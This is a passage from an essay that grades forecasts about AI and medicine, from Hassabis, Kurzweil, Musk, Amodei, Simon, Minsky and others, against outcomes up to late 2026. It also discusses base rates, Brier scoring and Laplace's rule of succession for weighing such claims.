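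He will probably miss the new date as well, since less than a month remains. A later 2026 profile, The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*, reported that the company still expected to begin human testing by the end of the year, but that nobody had yet taken any of its drugs. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding on November 17, and Hassabis spoke of "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials" but gave no date. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) noted that the company also hadn't disclosed which drug it would test first.

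Other companies have moved faster, so Isomorphic's delay is weak evidence about AI drug design as a whole. Shimabukuro mentions rentosertib, whose developers published phase 2a trial results in 2025. But no drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, with an FDA decision due in early 2027. If it is approved, its claim to be the first would be disputed, because Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

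Hassabis also said on the CBS program *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that ending all disease might be within reach in the next decade or so. According to The Decoder's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion to scale AI drug discovery*, by May 2026 he was describing a "mission to solve all disease", a goal with no date. If Isomorphic's first drug enters trials at the end of 2026 and takes the average 7.5 years to complete them, it will finish in mid-2034, less than a year before that decade ends.

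### Kurzweil's dates

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has been making forecasts like Amodei's for much longer. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019. That year, life expectancy in the world's longest-lived population was about 15 years short of 100.

More recently he has forecast that the early 2030s will bring "longevity escape velocity", the point at which each year of medical progress adds at least a year to the time people have left. The idea is older than the current AI boom. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) sided with those who thought a modest success against aging would lead to much larger ones. Amodei suggests that people might reach escape velocity once they live to 150.

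Kurzweil's newer forecast is easier to check than a doubled lifespan, because it requires life expectancy to rise by about a year every year. That is four or five times the average pace between 1990 and 2019. Amodei's doubling, spread over ten years, would require life expectancy to rise by eight years every year, about 36 times the 1990–2019 average.

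## Predictions that were met and forecasts that were too slow

Most of the predictions discussed so far gave dates that were too early, but they are also the ones people remember. AI developers have met some short deadlines. Many careful forecasters made the opposite mistake to Musk's and expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did.

### Deadlines that developers met

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best high school mathematicians. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament that asked when AI would win a gold medal there. The 169 participants included experts in the subjects being forecast and superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3 percent and the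 experts 8.6 percent, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A confident prediction in 2022 that AI would win gold within three years would have seemed as rash as Musk's robotaxi predictions, but it would have been correct.

OpenAI says it has met a shorter deadline. In October 2025 Sam Altman said the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. "We may totally fail at this goal," he added, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the same date, which The Information called a "very specific prediction".

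On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The supporting figures show how much help the intern needs. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in over half of the successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had stepped in at least once. The definition also includes tasks of a few days, and people probably intervened even more often in those, since OpenAI found that agents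 need more steering as tasks get more complex.

Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute the claim. The company's most striking number is that by mid-August, agents in the research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. This is weaker evidence than it looks. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, it measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends all night on a useless experiment still adds to the total.

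OpenAI met its deadline by its own definition and count, and outsiders can't check either. Its next deadline, for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be harder to meet with a generous definition, because a researcher is supposed to need much less direction than an intern.

### Cautious forecasters and fast benchmarks

The Olympiad was the biggest surprise in the 2022 tournament, but the participants also underestimated AI on the benchmarks MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

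| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvement in language models drove all four results, so the superforecasters made one large mistake about the speed of AI rather than four separate ones. Multiplying their probabilities as if the results were independent gives odds of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. The experts' probabilities give about one in 500.

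The experts may have done better on AI because people who work on a technology expect more of it, rather than because they understood AI better. They also expected more progress in climate technology, where they were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

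Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat the trend formula.

#### The same mistake in 2025 and 2026

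Experts who had seen the first surprises still guessed too low. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel on how many of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the best model would solve. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

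A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Before that, the four best models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The experts' 2026 forecast of 14 percent comes to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. The sample is small, but the forecast for the end of 2030 is hard to defend because a model reached it within weeks.

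A later survey had a similar result. In spring 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that a model would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

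AI improved fastest in mathematics. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The two scores aren't strictly comparable. The original set had 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version with 43, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. But the correction can't account for most of the rise. Even if 42 percent of the Tier 4 problems were faulty, and the best model of July 2025 had solved them all without getting credit, its true score would still have been under 50 percent.

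### The AI Digest survey for 2025

People who expected rapid progress made more accurate forecasts about benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, invited its readers and followers on X to forecast AI developments in 2025. Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Of the 421 respondents, 73 percent said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

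| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
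| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath look almost perfect, but both were partly lucky. The RE-Bench result, on a scale where a score of 1 matches the standard set by human experts, comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and a stronger model might have scored higher. The FrontierMath result dates from before the benchmark's faulty problems were corrected.

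Respondents' forecasts for Cybench were much too low. Some who explained their reasoning said the test was hard but didn't extrapolate from the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny.

The forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified, possibly because the benchmark was flawed. Epoch AI doubted this, because earlier analyses had put the error rate between 5 and 10 percent. But in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of these, or 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That would limit a model that hadn't seen the problems in training to around 84 percent. Different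 models had together solved 87 percent of the problems, but OpenAI also found that some of them were in models' training data. The forecast score of 88 percent was probably out of reach however good the models became.

#### Risk, revenue and public concern

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would go from low to medium, 65 percent that the rating for models acting on their own would do the same, and 30 percent that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would go from medium to high. All three happened. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion.)

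Epoch AI counts the 30 percent forecast as an underestimate, though events with a 30 percent chance happen fairly often. The respondents' reasoning is more informative. Many argued that models wouldn't invent truly new threats, which seems to have been right. But a model could also reach the high rating by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training in biology or a similar field, and respondents were wrong not to expect that.

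The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The three companies' annualized revenue, or current revenue scaled up to a full year, was almost double the median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the combined total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8 times. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

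The respondents were more excited about AI than almost anyone, yet they underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They also greatly overestimated how many Americans would worry about technology. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### How the authors of AI 2027 graded it

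In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI automates all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Although the title suggests a forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, later said that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", according to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025). It is still fair to test the scenario against events, as long as a miss isn't counted against its authors' best guess.

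*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated, for each measurable prediction, how fast reality had moved compared with the AI 2027 scenario, with 100 percent meaning exactly on schedule. The overall figure was about 65 percent. At that pace, events that take a year in the scenario take about eighteen and a half months.

The scenario places the jump from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, which runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the jump to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

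In July 2026 they added that a preliminary analysis of newer data put the pace at about 75 percent. Without their adjustment for slower growth, that pace would bring the jump forward to between August 2027 and December 2028.

The choice of average makes almost as much difference as the new data. The February figures ranged from 58 to 66 percent when the authors averaged over categories of prediction. When they averaged over individual predictions, the mean was 75 percent and the median 84 percent. (The mean of 75 percent only happens to match the July figure.)

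Suppose, for example, that six predictions about computing power all came in at 90 percent of the expected pace, one about a benchmark at 40 percent and one about a company's value at 40 percent. The mean of the eight is 78 percent, but the mean of the three categories is 57 percent. Averaging by category makes sense when predictions in a category tend to succeed or fail together. Otherwise, the six predictions about computing power would count one trend six times. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the category averages, which also make their scenario look less accurate.

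The grade for one prediction depends on which version is used. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete grew at 104 percent of the pace in a central run of the 2025 forecasting model, but at only 66 percent of the pace in the graph originally shared, which was too steep because of an error. The lower grade is fairer for the published prediction because readers saw that graph, though the higher one is better evidence of whether the underlying model was any good.

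The other errors in AI 2027 went in both directions. It predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. It also predicted that a leading AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, a value OpenAI reached by October. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

They judged that most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 were also on schedule. The scenario had personal-assistant agents struggling to catch on while coding agents began to transform programming, which is a good account of what happened. It also had programmers instructing agents through Slack and Teams, which they conceded hadn't become especially common.

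### The skeptics' records

Rodney Brooks has reviewed his 2018 forecasts every January. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judged that they had held up well but were overall "a little too optimistic", although he believes many readers in 2018 found them very pessimistic.

Brooks's record is good partly because most of his forecasts say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they can fail only if it happens sooner. For example, he wrote that electric cars would reach 30 percent of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5 percent. The forecast counts as accurate, even though Brooks now calls that date "probably wildly optimistic".

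Forecasts that something will happen by a given date are a harder test. Brooks expected paying tourists to be taking short spaceflights more than once a week by 2026, but they aren't. He also expected conversational software with a long memory to be in use by 2025, which he says was too optimistic.

Brooks's best-known success was predicting that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published the main idea. He counts large language models, which rely on a method from a 2017 paper, as that next big thing. The timing was excellent, but Brooks himself explains that these models use the same kind of networks as deep learning, but with many more layers. Under the rules for grading Musk, this forecast is only partly met because the models don't satisfy the "beyond deep learning" condition.

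Brooks was most clearly too slow in his forecast for driverless taxis. In 2018 he wrote that a service in a major American city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would come no earlier than 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years ahead of his date. He created a category called "hemming and hawing" for such cases, and doesn't count this one as an error because Waymo's staff remotely instruct cars that get stuck, and the cars can't stop everywhere a human driver would.

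The remote help matters, because during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked intersections while they waited for staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. But passengers had been riding for some time in cars with nobody at the wheel, and Brooks's original wording didn't rule out remote help. He has a better case on the stopping places, which he did specify. A neutral grader would probably still call the forecast too slow.

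Brooks judged himself more strictly on a related forecast, that such services wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In mid-2026 he agreed to count services that use remote help, and he still expected to be right because Waymo would have to grow from ten cities to 50 during 2027. Waymo was already in 15 by October 2026, but it would still have to more than triple that number in a year.

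#### Gary Marcus

In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence, which few commentators do. He was highly confident that AI would replace less than 10 percent of the workforce and, contrary to Musk, that AGI would not arrive that year. Both predictions were correct. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

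That is about what high confidence should produce, but many of the claims were easy to get right. Around half of the 17 were predictions that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, false statements by chatbots or OpenAI's habit of previewing products long before release. The no-change formula that beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament would have done well on these too.

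The score also leaves out the eight predictions Marcus was less sure of. One, made with medium confidence, was that 2025 "could well be" the year major AI companies' valuations started to fall. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April to $500 billion in October. Marcus then wrote that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, though valuations might rise before they fell. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Because Marcus gave no date for the fall, his later prediction can't yet be shown to be wrong.

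His firmest unresolved prediction is that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. With less than a month of 2026 left, it has held so far under the more demanding definitions of AGI, though Huang and Musk would presumably say it has already failed.

### Errors about capability and deployment

In a remark that Epoch AI quotes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. A similar pattern, in which forecasters always underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how fast people will put it to use, probably doesn't hold.

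The best test is to look at people who forecast both.

| Forecasters | Capability | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament participants (2022) | Too slow on all four AI results | Too fast on carbon capture |
| AI Digest respondents | Two close, two too slow, one too fast | Too slow on revenue |
| Authors of AI 2027 | Too fast on SWE-bench Verified | Slightly too slow on revenue |
| Brooks | Too fast on conversational software with a long memory | Too slow on driverless taxis, too fast on electric cars |

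Only the tournament participants fit the pattern, and their deployment error wasn't about AI. The pattern seems strong mainly because different people made the capability and deployment forecasts. Forecasting researchers ask cautious people about benchmarks, and those people guess too low, while executives with something to sell promise too much about their products. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 dates that executives had given for self-driving cars as of 2017. Eighteen of those dates had passed by the end of 2025, and he counts all 18 as missed, though his standard is strict. Such executives are often too early about capability as well, as Musk was about human-level AI. A forecaster's habits and incentives are therefore a better guide to the direction of an error than whether the forecast is about capability or deployment.

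Deployment also includes changes that happen at different speeds. Revenue can grow quickly because customers can start paying for software within minutes. Getting useful work from it takes longer because companies have to check its output and change how they operate. This fits McKinsey's finding that many more large firms were scaling AI agents in 2026, but the share of firms seeing any effect on profit hadn't risen. A forecaster could have greatly underestimated AI companies' sales in 2025 while greatly overestimating how much their customers gained.

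## How forecasters weigh such claims against base rates

A forecaster who hears that human-level AI will arrive within two years can ask how earlier claims of that kind turned out. The reference class goes back to a banquet in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957, where Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, told an audience of operations researchers that some machines could already think, learn and create.

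Simon had prepared the speech with the computer scientist Allen Newell. In the published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics considered to have real aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about how such programs behave.

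All four missed their deadline of November 1967. No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, so the chess prediction took 39 and a half years instead of ten. The best early candidate for the theorem is a program's 1996 proof, which settled an algebra question open since the 1930s. The music prediction is harder to grade because it didn't specify which critics had to be convinced, but nothing a computer had composed by 1967 came close to general acceptance.

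Psychologists in the 1960s didn't write most of their theories as programs, but many began to describe the mind as a processor of information, so a defender could make some case for the prediction about psychology. Simon did write his theories as programs, and the psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein note that he regarded programs that simulate thought as theories in their own right. He seems to have expected his colleagues to agree with him much sooner than they did.

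Some people objected at the time. A chess expert quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* laughed at the prediction because he "knew too much about chess". The mathematician Richard Bellman thought the forecasts "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", according to Simon and Newell's 1958 *Letter to the Editor—Reply*. In his own *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, Bellman offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", by which they should never make negative predictions. There is some logic in this, because a claim that a machine will never do something can be proven wrong on any day. Someone who predicts that it will can always ask for more time, unless they name a date as Simon and Newell did.

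Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) remarks on how much well-informed people expected within about ten years. They set no deadline for their largest claim, that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, saying only that this would happen "in a visible future".

In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. That deadline passed in 1985, and the prediction still hasn't come true.

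### The dispute over Minsky's forecast

The most extreme forecast of the period was attributed to Marvin Minsky of MIT, who later said he had been misquoted. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, reported that Minsky expected a machine as intelligent as an average person in three to eight years. A few months later it would be a genius, and a few months after that "its powers will be incalculable."

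The article gives some reason to believe Minsky. It misnames Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, as "Ronald". It also reports that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes, and that Papert needed a page of instructions to explain to it that Mary didn't eat her little lamb. A researcher at that stage would have had to be very optimistic to expect an artificial genius by the end of the decade.

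The dispute affects Minsky's record more than the base rate. Darrach checked the forecast with other AI researchers, and many thought it a little wishful. A common reply was "give us 15 years", and that deadline also passed, in 1985. Darrach also wrote that a chess program would probably beat the masters in four or five years, and the chess forecast failed a second time.

| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Result |
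|---|---|---|---|
| Computer as world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | Missed by about 30 years |
| Important theorem found by a computer | 1957 | 1967 | Missed by about 29 years, or more |
| Computer music that critics value | 1957 | 1967 | Missed |
| Most psychological theories as programs | 1957 | 1967 | Missed |
| Machines capable of any human work | 1965 | 1985 | Missed, still not met |
| Machine as intelligent as an average person (attributed to Minsky) | 1970 | 1973 to 1978 | Missed |
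| The same, according to his colleagues | 1970 | 1985 | Missed |

None of the seven came true on time, but they count as far fewer than seven independent tests, because Simon was behind five of them and all seven came from a small group who knew one another and shared a view of how hard the problem was. The chess forecast may not belong in a reference class for human-level AI. When a professor asked about it decades later, Simon (1998) replied, in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, that the four predictions had nothing to do with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

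### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

Forecasters can use a larger collection of predictions to avoid relying on a few famous names. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the stated year if the forecaster gave one with a 50 percent chance. Some cases needed judgment, because "within thirty years" could mean a range or a final date.

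Armstrong and Sotala classified 95 predictions of human-level AI, labeling 62 expert and 33 non-expert. The predictions often differed by fifty years or more. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34 percent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39 percent) of the non-expert ones. Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed, and their lead times were similar to those of the rest.

Almost two thirds of the predictions (61 of 95) fell outside the popular range, so the data are less tidy than people often suggest when they cite them as proof that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert cluster weak evidence.

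They also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictions by people whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. A later analysis, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, found almost no relationship between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI (a correlation of −0.017).

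Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to predict AI badly. People develop good judgment when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts AI in twenty years has to wait that long for feedback.

#### An error in the data

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. It had a column for whether the prediction relied on "expert authority", and exactly 62 predictions had that label. An AI researcher who built a model counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

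Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. In the table, "AGI" refers to people who work specifically on general intelligence, and "AI" refers to other AI researchers.

| Group | Predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicting AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

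He warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". Even so, the groups look quite different. The people working on general intelligence expected it soonest. They may have known more, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to choose that career, and the table can't separate the two explanations.

Selection also affects who speaks publicly. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* reports that surveys gave median dates about a decade later than voluntary public statements did. Researchers who think human-level AI is sixty years away have little reason to announce that view, and little chance of press coverage if they do.

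The same problem makes the early field look more optimistic than it was. All six predictions from before 1980 in the cleaned dataset expected AI sooner than the overall median of 30 years, according to AI Impacts (2015). If each prediction had an even chance of falling on either side of the median, all six would be early only one time in 64. But the answers to a larger survey from that period were not unusually optimistic, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. Simon, and Minsky in Life magazine, were more outspoken and less cautious than their profession as a whole.

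#### Shorter lead times

Many of today's claims have much shorter lead times than those Armstrong and Sotala collected. Musk's April 2024 prediction had a lead time of about 20 months, and Amodei's March 2025 prediction about AI-written code had one of six months at most. A base rate from twenty-year forecasts may not apply to such claims, because someone who expects a result in six months is often looking at an early version of the product.

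Short deadlines also give forecasters prompt feedback. Within two years of Musk's 2024 prediction, anyone could check that he had missed his 2025 deadlines. Forecasters who name close dates could therefore become much better calibrated than Simon's generation if they learn from the results.

### How often technology forecasts come true

A broader reference class, which includes forecasts of more ordinary technologies, contains many that came true. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) and judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, though about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had. Forecasts in those fields probably did better because a long, steady fall in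 the cost of chips made progress easier to extrapolate.

The best public record for AI predictions comes from the State of AI Report, which counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits. Its publisher, Air Street Capital, invests in AI companies, so it has both inside knowledge and an interest in the field looking successful.

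Among its forecasts from 2018 to 2024, the report did best on what companies would build and sell, scoring 75 percent with half credit included. Research forecasts scored 63 percent, hardware 44 percent, and geopolitics and investment 38 percent each, though the investment score comes from just four forecasts. More of the misses had the wrong date than the wrong direction. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model. It graded this a miss the next year, but the prediction later came true.

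Whether a 48 percent success rate is good depends on how likely the predicted events were. It would be poor for predicting sunrises but excellent for predicting which company will fail. Most of the report's forecasts are of specific, unusual events, so a reader who assumed none of them would happen would have been wrong surprisingly often.

#### Why a list of loud claims looks worse

In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger listed five settled forecasts, only one of them correct. The four wrong forecasts were Hinton's on radiologists, Musk's on AI smarter than any human, Altman's on agents and Amodei's on code. The correct one was the Olympiad gold medal, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet on against the researcher Paul Christiano.

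Selection alone could produce a rate that low. Suppose experts make 100 bold predictions and 50 come true. If 8 percent of the failures become famous but only 2 percent of the successes do, the public remembers four failures and one success. The success rate among remembered predictions is then 20 percent, even though the experts were right half the time.

Chance could also explain much of the ledger's low hit rate. If each of its five claims had a 48 percent chance of success, the State of AI Report's rate, there would still be a 21 percent chance of one hit or none. The two calculations show that one in five is a very weak estimate of how often AI predictions come true, but not that the ledger's claims were good ones.

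The two lists also don't distinguish between confidence levels. Yudkowsky put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 16 percent or more. That counts as a hit in the ledger, although he was far from certain it would happen. A better score has to account for the stated probability.

### Scoring the forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 95 percent chance scores 0.95², or about 0.90, while someone who gave it a 20 percent chance scores 0.2², or 0.04. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

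A forecaster gets her best expected Brier score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has a 70 percent chance. If she says 70 percent, her expected score is 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). If she exaggerates to 95 percent, it worsens to 0.27, because the penalty if the event doesn't happen rises from 0.49 to 0.90.

The Brier score penalizes excessive caution as heavily as overconfidence. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal. When it won one, their forecast scored 0.95, slightly worse than the 0.90 for a failed claim made at 95 percent.

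Most public AI predictions don't include a number, so a grader has to choose one, and the result can depend on that choice. If Musk's "probably" about AI smarter than any one human meant 55 to 90 percent, the range on Tetlock's list, his Brier score is between 0.30 and 0.81. Redwood read Amodei's forecast about code as a 65 percent chance within six months, which gives a score of 0.42.

Another problem with deadlines is that a forecaster who gives an event a high chance by July 7 gets the same bad score whether it happens on July 14 or never. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, avoided this by turning each person's answers into a curve with a probability for every year. A forecaster can earn partial credit for being close by giving a curve, but not by saying only "next year". The lack of partial credit is no reason to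 change the grade afterward.

### Deciding how much to trust the forecaster

A track record can also help forecasters decide how much weight to give the next claim. Suppose a reliable forecaster's claims come true 80 percent of the time and an unreliable one's 20 percent, and a new forecaster is equally likely to be either. The unreliable forecaster is four times as likely to miss (80 percent against 20), so each miss divides the odds of reliability by four. After three independent misses, even odds fall to 1 to 64, or about a 1.5 percent chance that the forecaster is reliable. The next claim then has about a 21 percent chance of coming true, just above the unreliable forecaster's 20 percent.

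The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If unreliable forecasters are right half the time, a forecaster who misses three times still has odds of about 1 to 16 of being reliable, or a chance of about 6 percent.

Whether the misses are independent matters even more. Musk missed seven of the eight driverless-car deadlines listed earlier, most of them because he underestimated how much work remained. Someone who makes that mistake one January will probably still be making it the next. If three misses come from one mistake, they count as only one piece of evidence, and the odds fall to 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 64.

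That would be too generous to Musk, because each missed deadline gave him a chance to correct the mistake. A single miss may be bad luck, but confidently setting another deadline with a similar lead time also shows something about how a forecaster handles evidence. The fair figure is somewhere between the two.

His misses are a strong reason to doubt his dates for driverless cars, a weaker reason to doubt his dates for AGI, and almost no reason to doubt that driverless cars will eventually work. Concluding from his record that robotaxis were impossible would have been a mistake, since Waymo now operates them.

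### Seventy years without success

A forecaster can count the years in which the event didn't happen instead of counting failed claims. Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession turns that count into a probability. After s successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then is an attempt, seventy years without human-level AI give the next year a chance of 1 in 72, or 1.4 percent.

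After n failures, the same rule gives a probability of m/(n + m + 1) for at least one success in the next m years. With n = 70, the probability for the next ten years is 10/81, or 12 percent.

The answer depends heavily on when the count begins. Someone who thinks researchers had no realistic chance before modern deep learning took off in 2012 would count only 14 years, which gives 1 in 16, or 6.3 percent. Starting in 1956 has an absurd implication. With no attempts yet made, the rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50 percent chance of finishing within a year.

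Counting in months or decades makes little difference, as long as the forecaster converts the answer properly. Seventy years are 840 months, and the chance of success in the next 12 is 12/853, which is again 1.4 percent. Counting something other than time can change the estimate greatly. Suppose the computing power devoted to AI doubles every year. Next year's computing power will then about equal that of all previous years combined, and if every unit counts as an attempt, the chance of success next year is about 50 percent.

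| What the forecaster counts | Chance of success next year |
|---|---|
| Years since 1956 | 1.4% |
| Years since 2012 | 6.3% |
| Computing power, if it doubles every year | About 50% |

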